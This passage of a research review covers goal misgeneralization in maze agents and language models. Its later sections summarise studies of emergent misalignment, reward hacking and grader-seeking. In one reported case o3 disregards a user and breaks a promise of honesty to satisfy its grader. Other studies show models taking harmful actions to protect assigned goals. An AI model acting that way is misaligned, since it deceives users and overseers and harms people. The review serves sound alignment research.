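The outcome was different when the two goals shared a feature. An agent that learned to reach a red diamond and then a red cross came to favour red even more strongly, but it favoured crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

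Brown and Young explain both results with a method they call latent policy gradients. It assigns a value to each colour and shape, adds the two to get the value of an object, and simulates how training changes these values. In a simplified version, training raises the value of the goal object to 1, and its colour and shape share any increase equally. If all values start at zero, the results are:

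| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the values of blue and diamond persist because training on a red cross does not reduce them. In the third row, red already has a value of 0.5 when the second stage begins. The red cross is therefore only 0.5 short of its target, and the cross shape gets half of that. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". Once a rat has learned that a light predicts food, it learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

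The last two rows differ only in training order, but they end with different values for diamond and cross. When the goals share no feature, the simplified method gives the same result in either order. Brown and Young likewise found strong order effects only when the goals shared a feature.

The full method allows for features that are easier or harder to learn. It has a list **w** of ten hidden numbers, one for each colour and shape, and a ten-by-ten table S that turns them into values. If the list **φ** has a 1 for each of an object's two features and a 0 for the others, the object's value is v = **φ** · S**w**. The predicted probability that an agent will reach the object when it is alone in the maze is eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). Complete training on a goal object *g* changes the hidden numbers to

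**w**_new = **w**_old + [(1/τ − v_g) / |Sᵀ**φ**_g|²] Sᵀ**φ**_g,

where τ is a constant that sets the final value of the goal. The simplified version is the special case in which τ is 1 and S leaves the hidden numbers unchanged. Brown and Young's best fit was τ = 0.698, which gives the goal a final value of about 1.43 and the agent an 81% chance of reaching it.

The fitted table S also shows which features matter most. If all values start at zero, training on a red cross puts 67% of the object's value on its shape and 33% on its colour. Training on a red diamond puts 56% on colour. The agents behaved similarly, with the one trained on a red diamond favouring red objects more strongly than diamonds.

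To measure the fit, Brown and Young compared the predicted and actual shares of the three possible outcomes: reaching one object, reaching the other or reaching neither. An error of zero would mean perfect predictions.

| Basis of the prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Equal chances for all three outcomes | 0.368 |
| Only the agent's last goal | 0.204 |
| All its goals, ignoring their order | 0.153 |
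| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 |
| Scores fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.092 |

The last row shows the best result possible for any method with one score per object, which requires 7,152 fitted numbers. Latent policy gradients use 57 for all 298 agents and close 79% of the gap between guessing and that limit. The method also worked on agents with two stages of training when Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage. Its error was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for guessing.

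The comparison strongly supports the claim that early goals persist, because predictions based only on the last goal are much worse. It provides little support for the method's account of order, because predictions that ignore order are almost as accurate.

### Shape, colour or a colour channel?

Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. When the red line wasn't blocking the way, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time.

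Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated this preference in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, using more than 1,000 agents in simpler mazes. They noticed that the agent received a shrunken picture of the maze, in which lines were invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. After they redrew the objects to remove this difference, most of their first 100 agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line.

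This seems to result from how computers store colours. An image has separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow combines red and green. An agent can learn to find a yellow line using either the red or the green channel, and both work equally well in training. If it relies on the green channel, a green line looks much more like its goal than a red line does. An apparent preference for shape may therefore be a preference for whatever shows up in one channel.

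The channel an agent used depended on chance, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek obtained agents with different preferences by changing only the random seed. The channel only partly explained these preferences. In one set of tests, agents' choices between red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in their choices between the yellow gem and the red line. There was also one exception among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, an agent that navigated well but strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

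An agent's choices can form a consistent ranking even when that ranking depends on a detail of the image format that no researcher had in mind. This is a problem for anyone who wants to infer a value from those choices. Brown and Young attribute the general preference for shape to their type of network, which processes images in small patches. They trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, so their results cannot show how much an individual agent's ranking depends on its random seed.

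### From the corner to the cheese

Brown and Young compared agents after training. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) instead tracked an apparent goal during training, so their experiment is closer to the proposed study of grokking.

They used a simplified version of a maze from Abdel Sadek and colleagues. A mouse moves around an open grid of 11 by 11 squares and earns a reward for reaching the cheese. In the main runs, the reward shrank by 2% for each extra step. The cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of training episodes and in a random square in the rest. The mouse and cheese can be arranged in only 14,520 ways, so the researchers could calculate the mouse's regret exactly.

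The mouse did not improve steadily. It typically went through three stages, with long plateaus and fairly abrupt changes between them:

1. **Drift.** The mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever it is and wherever the cheese is. It sometimes bumps into the outer wall.
2. **Corner.** The mouse heads for the top-left corner without bumping into walls, and it picks up the cheese if the cheese lies in that direction.
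3. **Cheese.** The mouse takes a shortest path to the cheese, wherever it is.

Elliott and colleagues repeated this experiment with 25 random seeds, and 23 of the runs showed all three stages. They identified the stages by measuring how far the mouse's move probabilities were from each of these patterns.

The second strategy works surprisingly well. A mouse that moves only up and left reaches about 29% of randomly placed cheese and all the cheese in the corner, so it succeeds in about 58% of training episodes. In the run that Elliott and colleagues describe in detail, the mouse was still heading for the corner after 2,000 training steps. If they had stopped training there, they would have had a clear case of goal misgeneralization.

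The corner stage appears only under some training settings. When each extra step reduced the reward by only 1% and at least 60% of episodes had randomly placed cheese, the mouse went straight from drifting to seeking the cheese. The mouse never learns to look elsewhere if the cheese is always in the corner, and training doesn't favour the corner if the cheese is always placed at random.

### When a simpler policy wins

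To explain these stages, Elliott and colleagues use the local learning coefficient, a measure of how complex a trained network is. It describes how precisely the weights have to be set for the network to behave as it does. Imagine changing all the weights slightly at random and keeping only the versions whose regret rises by less than some small amount ε. As ε shrinks, the share of versions that qualify shrinks roughly in proportion to

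ε^λ,

where λ is the local learning coefficient. A low λ means that many small changes to the weights make little difference. In an ordinary statistical model, where every parameter has its own separate effect, λ is half the number of parameters.

Elliott and colleagues could not calculate λ exactly for their network, so they estimated it. They varied the weights at random near their trained values, with a bias towards those values and towards low regret. They then multiplied the average rise in regret by 1,000 to get the estimate.

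| Stage | Mean estimate of λ | Standard deviation | Parameters in an ordinary model with the same λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 28 | 6 | 57 |
| Corner | 126 | 47 | 252 |
| Cheese | 329 | 85 | 657 |

At each transition, regret fell and the estimate of λ rose, both sharply. The ratio between the two changes differed from one transition to the next, so the estimate did not simply mirror regret. During the cheese stage, λ gradually fell again although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed, which suggests that training was moving towards a simpler way to produce the same behaviour.

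The theory behind the experiment treats learning as a competition between policies, meaning ways of choosing moves. It concerns an idealized learner that starts with a spread of possible weights and updates their probabilities after every episode. After n episodes, the learner favours the policy with the lowest value of

nG + λ log n,

where G is the policy's regret and log is the natural logarithm. The first term penalizes poor performance, and the second penalizes complexity. Because n grows much faster than log n, performance matters more and more as the learner gains experience.

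Now compare a simple policy with a more complex one that performs better. Let δG be the extra regret of the simple policy and δλ the extra complexity of the better one. The simple policy wins as long as

δλ > (n / log n) δG.

For the corner and cheese stages, δλ is about 329 − 126 = 203. After 10,000 episodes, n / log n is about 1,086, so the simpler policy is favored if its extra regret is below 203 / 1,086, or about 0.19. After 100,000 episodes, n / log n is about 8,686, and the limit falls to about 0.023. An episode's reward is at most 1, so an extra regret of 0.19 is like missing an immediate reward in nearly one episode out of five.

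These numbers only illustrate how the condition works and do not predict when a trained mouse will change its behaviour. Each training step in the experiment used 9,600 episodes, so 10,000 episodes amount to about one step. In the main runs, heading for the corner gives about 0.37 more regret than going to the cheese, because the mouse misses all cheese below it or to its right. With that value, the condition would put the change at about 4,600 episodes, before the end of the first training step. The mouse that was still heading for the corner after 2,000 steps had been through about 19 million episodes.

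Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out how their idealized learner relates to ordinary training, which adjusts one set of weights a little at a time. A mouse may keep a poor policy because small adjustments take a long time to reach a better one. The experiment therefore supports the theory's qualitative prediction that training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret, but not its predictions about when this happens.

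The condition also adds to Abdel Sadek and colleagues' argument about rare levels. If only 2% of episodes distinguish the corner from the cheese, heading for the corner adds at most 0.02 to the regret. With the same difference in complexity, the idealized learner could favour the corner for about 118,000 episodes. A wrong goal is therefore most likely to last when it is much simpler than the intended one and seldom reduces reward.

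### A goal that changes at the jump

Like a grokking network, the mouse changes its behaviour abruptly after a long plateau. But the mouse is still losing reward during its plateaus, whereas a grokking network has already fitted its training data. Complexity also seems to change in the opposite direction, because grokking usually ends in a method that needs smaller weights, while reward pushes the mouse towards a policy whose weights must be set more precisely.

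The most important difference for a study of alignment is that the apparent goal in the grid is part of what the mouse learns, whereas a researcher adds an output rule to arithmetic. When the mouse switches from the corner to the cheese, its apparent goal changes and it also gains an ability, because it starts to move right and down when the cheese is there.

This transition is nearly the reverse of a sharp left turn, since the mouse becomes more capable and its apparent goal moves closer to the intended one. But it is little evidence against Soares's prediction, which concerns situations where training doesn't correct the wrong goal. Here, most training episodes had randomly placed cheese, so the reward kept penalizing the wrong goal until the mouse stopped pursuing it.

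In Brown and Young's experiment, training the agents on a red cross did not penalize their interest in blue diamonds, because the second-stage mazes contained none, and the interest lasted. The corner policy, by contrast, reduced the mouse's reward and disappeared. These results fit the earlier prediction that a network would mostly keep a preference for even answers if training began to accept either answer. Brown and Young mention grokking as a reason to think early values might fade with much longer training, but they did not test this.

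Elliott and colleagues also estimated λ using only episodes in which the change of goal should not affect behavior. In these episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, so a mouse that seeks the corner and a mouse that seeks the cheese both behave perfectly. The estimate often jumped, or started to change faster, when the mouse switched to seeking the cheese wherever it was, but these estimates were much noisier than the others. If the method became more reliable, it could help researchers notice a change of goal before it showed in the agent's behavior.

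### Is "go up and left" only a rule?

All this assumes that the mouse has a goal that can change. A sceptic could reply that the drifting mouse has only an extremely simple output rule. It gives probability one half to up and one half to left in all 14,520 arrangements, a policy that Elliott and colleagues describe as constant. The adding network is more sophisticated in one respect, because its refusal rule depends on which numbers are in the question.

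The drifting mouse still passes some tests for having a goal. Because the grid has walls around it, the mouse reaches the corner from any starting square, and would do so even if someone pushed it off course. A marble on a tilted tray also ends up in the lowest corner from any starting point, and we can explain why without saying the marble has a goal.

The corner stage is harder to judge. The mouse now takes a shortest path and reacts to the cheese, but its behaviour still fits a short list of instructions: never move right or down, don't walk into a wall, go straight up if the cheese is directly above, and go straight left if it is directly to the left. Even the cheese stage needs little more than comparing two positions. The mouse can move up if the cheese is higher up, and left if it is further left. This always works in an open grid, so the mouse never has to predict where a move will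 lead. A table with 14,520 entries, only about one and a half times the size of the table for addition modulo 97, could produce the same behaviour.

Elliott and colleagues saw one policy replace another. "Seeks the corner" and "seeks the cheese" are convenient descriptions of what the policies achieve, so it would be misleading to say that one value replaced another.

Walls inside the grid would make the question easier to answer. If the direct way to the corner is blocked and the mouse first has to go down and to the right, a mouse that only moves up and left will get stuck, while one that steers towards the corner will find a way round. Elliott and colleagues suggest extending their work to mazes, but their reason is to study how the mouse behaves in situations it has not trained on.

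Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse ignored it and still found its way through new mazes to the corner. A fixed direction of movement could not explain this, because the route was different in every maze. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere within a small region near the corner during training, the mouse still headed for the corner. It relied less on location only once the region was quite large.

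Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the inner workings of an agent of this type. It was trained in mazes where the cheese was somewhere in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right. In new mazes, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. They used three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the two routes split, to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese. These predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after the researchers allowed for the length of the walk. So neither "it wants the cheese" nor "it wants the corner" adequately describes the agent.

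Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128 about halfway through the network, whose activity marked the position of the cheese. To test whether the agent used this information, they replaced the channels' activity with activity from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the point of decision changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

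They could redirect the agent by raising a single number in one of these channels, out of 32,768 at that stage of the network. The agent then often walked towards the corresponding place in the maze, though there was no cheese there. This worked less well for places far from the usual route to the corner. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect, so the network probably tracked the cheese in other ways too.

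These results answer part of the sceptic's objection. The same internal marker leads to different moves in different mazes, and changing the marker changes where the agent goes. This is much more like having a target than following the rule "go up and left". The results do not show that the agent predicts the effects of its moves, because the marker represents where the cheese is, not where the agent will be after its next step.

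Brown and Young's agents also had to find their way around walls. When an agent trained on red crosses has to choose between a red ring and a blue cross, its attraction to red competes with its attraction to crosses. In the fitted model, these attractions have different strengths and add up, so a red cross should beat both objects. This competition, which the adding network lacks, is a small-scale version of weighing one standard against another. It extends even to objects with colours or shapes that the agent never pursued in training, though the task is always walking to an object in a maze.

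Researchers could combine the strengths of these studies by training a mouse in walled mazes, with the cheese often in the corner, and saving copies of the network throughout training. They could then test the copy from each plateau by blocking the route to the corner and editing any channels that mark the position of the cheese. If the early mouse got stuck in dead ends and the later one found a way round, the first transition would be from a rule about directions to something more like a goal. If both found a way round but headed for different places, the sceptic would find it much harder to deny that a goal had changed.

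## How trained patterns and values generalize in language models

A language model learns about justice, fraud and good manners before its developers try to shape its behaviour, whereas a maze agent starts from random weights and learns only about mazes. A narrow set of examples could therefore teach a language model a surface pattern, a general standard or something in between. Toy experiments are meant to help explain language models, and some researchers have tested directly what these models carry over from training to new situations.

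### Separating a value from a surface feature

Suppose an AI assistant sees a patient repeatedly choose doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, even when that means a longer wait. By coincidence, these doctors all specialize in family medicine. An assistant that has picked up the patient's value will recommend any doctor who explains things well, while one that has picked up the surface pattern will recommend only family doctors. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, use this example to introduce a test of which one language models learn. It works much like moving the coin in CoinRun:

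1. The model reads a list of up to 40 choices that one user made between two AI tools. The user always picks the tool that combines a certain value with a certain surface feature. For example, they might prefer a tool that avoids harm and uses formal language to one that is fair and uses informal language.
2. The researchers then swap the surface features. The model has to predict whether the user would pick an informal tool that avoids harm or a formal tool that is fair.
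3. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value. A model that always follows the value scores 1, one that always follows the surface feature scores 0, and one that guesses scores about 0.5.

The values include moral duties, such as keeping promises and repairing past wrongs, and five of the social values in Schwartz's theory. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate how shallow the candidate surface features were and kept 20 of the features. Nine models each answered 12,000 questions.

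The average score was 0.30, and every model scored below 0.5. Ashkinaze and colleagues also ran one variation in which the models reasoned step by step before answering and another in which the instructions were to go by the deeper value.

| Model, from highest to lowest standard score | Step-by-step reasoning | Standard test | Told to follow the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
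| Llama 3 8B | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

Larger models did slightly worse overall. The smaller model scored higher in three of five same-family comparisons, and the gap was widest between the two Llama models. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the scores, apparently because the written reasoning often focused on the surface features.

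A model that ignored the examples would score about 0.5, so the low scores mean that the models learned from the examples, but mostly learned the surface feature. Longer lists of examples made almost no difference, which makes sense because every example paired the value with the feature and so gave no information about which mattered. The models also seem to have had more trouble inferring the user's value than applying it, since they matched values to options accurately when Ashkinaze and colleagues told them which values were at stake. People predicted the user's choice 91% of the time, but they knew the user's value in advance, so this does not show how well people would do on the main test.

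The examples fit both rules equally well, so a low score is not exactly a mistake. The benchmark measures inductive bias, as Kharitonov and Chaabouni did with strings of letters. The model predicts what a user would choose based on the user's values, not its own, and its weights do not change, so a model with excellent values could still score 0. The newest of these models dates from April 2025, so the slight disadvantage of larger models may not hold for the far more capable ones released since.

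The result still matters for anyone who uses an output rule as a stand-in for values. These models could recognize harm avoidance and fairness, but they mostly followed the choice of words. This suggests that having richer concepts available is not enough to make a large model turn a rule into something richer.

### A narrow habit that changes a model broadly

Training can also change a model far more than the examples require. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered a request for code with insecure code and didn't mention the security flaws. They then asked the model eight questions they had selected, none of them about programming. It gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should rule over humans, about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave almost none. Because the researchers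 chose the questions, 20% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary conversation.

In one control experiment especially relevant to output rules, they kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. A model trained this way showed almost no broad misalignment. Like the original model, it had learned to write insecure code, but it had not learned to give it covertly to users who had not asked for it.

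Renaming "no answer" as "purple" cannot affect what an arithmetic network learns, but a few words about why the user wanted the code determined whether GPT-4o learned a narrow habit or a broad one.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. They produced the effect even in a tiny language model with half a billion weights. To see how it develops, they trained a small add-on that shifts a model's activity along a single direction. That direction turned sharply within a short stretch of training, at about the same time as the model began to misbehave.

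Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, looked for sudden changes in a model's answers during training. They compared the range of answers the model gave at different points, and used another language model to judge how much of the change concerned alignment rather than other qualities, such as wordiness. The answers changed only after a peak in the gradient, which measures how strongly training is pushing on the weights. Grokking has a similar lag between changes in the weights and changes in the answers.

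Learning to cheat can lead a model to misbehave more broadly, as training on insecure code can. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes openly available models that learned to cheat on their tasks during reinforcement learning, which reinforces whatever outputs score well. The models also misbehaved in other ways, and did so more when they reasoned about the cheat in writing. Good conduct can also generalize. When OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward beneficial traits in realistic scenarios, it found improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training had not covered.

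### What a rule can spread to

These results are a better argument for using output rules as stand-ins for values than any of the arithmetic experiments. The rule "put a security flaw in the code" is about as narrow as "refuse these ten numbers", yet training on it changed behavior in many kinds of situations, including new ones. That breadth is much of what distinguishes a value from a fixed response. If narrow rules and broad dispositions are connected in this way, studying what happens to a rule could help researchers understand values.

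But the connection has to exist before the training starts. GPT-4o had already been trained on a lot of text in which people who secretly sabotage others' work also lie, manipulate and seek power. Training that makes the model more like a saboteur can therefore make those behaviors more likely too. Researchers found similar shifts in internal activity in several misaligned models, which suggests that training strengthened a character the models could already play. The adding network has no such character, because it has learned only how 97 symbols combine.

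A formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, makes part of this argument exact. Let z be 1 for outputs that show some trait and 0 for the others, and let p and p′ be the probabilities of an output before and after a training step. Then

change in the share of outputs with the trait = Cov(p′/p, z),

where the covariance is taken over outputs from the model before the step. Suppose half of a model's answers are polite, and a training step makes each polite answer 1.2 times as likely and each of the others 0.8 times as likely. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the share of polite answers rises from 50% to 60%. This can happen even if nobody rewards politeness, as long as the polite answers also tend to be the correct ones.

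*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a toy model, a table giving the probability of each possible output. A hidden quality determines the reward, and a separate trait correlates with that quality without affecting the reward. The trait became more common during training when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. But a trait that no output displays cannot become more or less common, however strongly it would correlate with reward.

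Honesty is a trait of this kind for the adding network because none of its outputs is a lie or a confession. This means z is 0 for every output, so the covariance is 0 whatever the training does. If the network writes its answers in digits, a tendency to give even answers can spread from one sum to another, but the only effect is more even answers.

The equation does not explain emergent misalignment by itself, because it describes how a trait changes on the questions used in training. GPT-4o misbehaved on other questions, which requires weights that affect both. A researcher could build a small version of that link into an arithmetic network:

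1. Train the network on addition and multiplication. Whenever a question includes a special "careless" symbol, the required answer is one too high, in both tasks.
2. Train it further on additions without the symbol, but with answers that are one too high.
3. Test it on multiplications without the symbol.

If the network's multiplications also came out one too high, but those of a network that had never seen the "careless" symbol did not, the first network would have learned a general mode and switched it on. That would be a reasonable small-scale model of how a narrow habit spreads. The mode would be far simpler than a character, but the experiment could show how strong the original link has to be for the habit to spread, and whether it spreads suddenly.

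### Pleasing the grader or the user

When a model starts to misbehave broadly, we can't tell from its outputs alone what it is aiming for. Two models can also behave equally well for different reasons. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied one such case, reward-seeking, where a model works out what its grader will reward and acts accordingly. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what users and developers want, a reward-seeking model gives the same outputs as one that is trying to do what they want, so we can't tell the two apart by counting good outputs.

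In one transcript from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for an odd number, but data attached to the request revealed a grader that rewarded even ones. The model explicitly disregarded the user to satisfy the grader. Højmark and colleagues chose this transcript because it is so clear, so it doesn't show how common such behaviour is. But it does illustrate that an output alone may not show why a model produced it. The adding network and o3 may both give an even number, but o3 did so because of what it believed about the grader.

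To test for this systematically, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about a fictional world in which the grader and another authority want opposite things. For example, the grader might reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops.
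2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and another copy on documents that reversed the two preferences.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used list comprehensions.

If R is the rate of list comprehensions, the result is

R(grader wants them, users don't) − R(users want them, grader doesn't).

The difference is positive when the model sides with the grader and negative when it sides with the users. The documents describe only what each authority wants, not how AI models respond, so the models cannot imitate an example.

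The test needs the two authorities to conflict. In an earlier version, the documents described only one authority at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law required list comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support European law, and started using list comprehensions. The researchers would have wrongly inferred that it cared about the law. They also kept the preferences out of the prompt because a capable model may suspect a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 did suspect a test and wrote the code that users would want.

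To check the method, they applied it to three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model. They had trained one copy to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three.

They then tested snapshots from one reinforcement learning run of o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete the task only by breaking that promise. Some documents described a grader that rewarded completing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, while others described the reverse.

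| Snapshot of o3 | Breaks promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Counting broken promises would not have revealed most of this. The late snapshot's honesty depended on what it believed about the grader. If a researcher had tested it only after it read that the grader rewards honesty, it would have looked more honest than the early snapshot, breaking 9% of its promises compared with 24%.

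Percentages near 0 or 100 have little room to move, so Højmark and colleagues mainly compare coding styles in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). On that scale, the differences in the table are about 0.75 and 4.2. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader also generally grew during the run, more clearly in some tests than in others. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and leadership. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat by exploiting flaws in its tests sided with the grader more strongly, shifting towards it by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

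The late snapshot changed its choice when its beliefs about the grader changed, which meets a mentalist requirement for preferences that the adding network could not meet. The method cannot show whether the model cares about reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, but it narrows down the motive much further than a count does.

One reason for caution is that the main tests all concern programming, and some models may be sensitive to graders there and not elsewhere. The documents may also have had side effects. In the early snapshot, both sets made the model break its promise much less often, perhaps because both mention honesty so much, so the differences between columns are more informative than the rates themselves. The result also may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports a student project that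 repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo and o3 differ in too many ways to say why.

### Why more varied training may not help

Training in varied environments is a standard remedy for wrong goals, and it helped in CoinRun, but it may backfire against reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward gets a high reward in every environment, so adding environments creates no new way for training to penalize it.

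Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) presents a mathematical framework for such effects. It attributes changes in how often a model shows a trait to separate training pressures. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

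A crude calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose training lasts 20 rounds, and each round doubles the strength of whichever strategies it rewards. In every environment, the model can succeed either through a habit that works only there or through reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader will score highly. Training rewards both. Reward-seeking starts out 1,000 times weaker than each habit.

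| Number of environments | Doublings of each habit | Doublings of reward-seeking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | Reward-seeking is still 1,000 times weaker |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | They are about equally strong |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | Reward-seeking is about 260 times stronger |

Real training is more complicated, partly because it can reinforce a strategy only if the model tries it, and a model may rarely try one that starts out so weak. *Physics of RL* explores a more careful toy model and reaches a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very unlikely and still dominate at the end if the training is varied enough. The less likely it is at first, the more varied the training must be. On a log-log plot of these two quantities, the boundary between where reward-seeking ends up dominating and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line.

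If the prediction is right, single-task networks are a poor guide to larger systems for another reason. A network trained only on addition has one environment, so a general strategy has no advantage over a habit. A rule could persist through every arithmetic experiment and still be replaced in a language model by a strategy that works across thousands of different tasks. Researchers could test this in small networks by training them on many algorithmic tasks at once, with a symbol in each question that shows which answer the grader will accept. They could then check whether the networks rely on the symbol more as the number of tasks grows.

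### From stated preference to action

A language model that consistently says it prefers honesty to success may not act on that preference. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) compared models' stated preferences with their behaviour. They asked several of Anthropic's models what they would most like to talk about, then let each one explore a virtual building with four rooms of letters. One room matched the model's stated interests, and the other three contained coding problems, repetitive tasks and insults. Stated preferences and behaviour generally agreed, including when the researchers added costs and rewards, but the agreement was weaker in some models and conditions.

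Højmark and colleagues found a looser connection between what o3 wrote and what it did. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two snapshots reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model acted to please the grader without mentioning the grader. In another transcript, a model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so its choice alone would have looked like loyalty to users.

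Other evidence suggests that a preference can guide a model's next action well but poorly predict how often the model will act that way in other settings. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct dilemmas in which it had to either do something harmful to protect a goal or give the goal up. In the simplest version, the model read a few lines and chose between two options with a single token.

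These choices showed something close to the weighing of standards that an output rule lacks. Jaipersaud and Creager first had the model compare goals with goals and harms with harms, which gave each goal a score for importance and each harm a score for severity. They then used the scores to predict its choices in new dilemmas with a formula of the form

log-odds of choosing harm ≈ a + b × importance − c × severity.

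This explained over half of the variation. A more important goal pushed the model towards harm by roughly the same amount whatever the harm was. Neither score has a counterpart in the refusal rule.

When the model had to make a choice and then act on it with a tool call, the choice predicted the action almost perfectly. This is evidence that such preferences are more than empty words. But how often the model did harm depended on how the researchers presented the dilemma. Adding a fictional story made the model more inclined to refuse, though the dilemmas stayed in roughly the same order from most to least risky. Harmful actions were more common when the model had to respond with a tool call instead of free text. They were less common when it had to discover the dilemma by reading through a mailbox, and rarer still when it had more to discover.

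That last decline could easily pass for good values. The rate of harmful actions is the product of two probabilities:

P(harmful action) = P(model settles the dilemma) × P(it chooses harm, if it settles the dilemma).

A 5% rate of harm could come from a model that always settles the dilemma and chooses harm one time in 20, or from one that settles only one dilemma in 10 and then chooses harm half the time. In the mailbox and similar settings, the low rates came mostly from runs in which the model never settled the dilemma, not from refusals. A model that got better at finding the relevant messages might therefore do more harm even if its preferences stayed the same.
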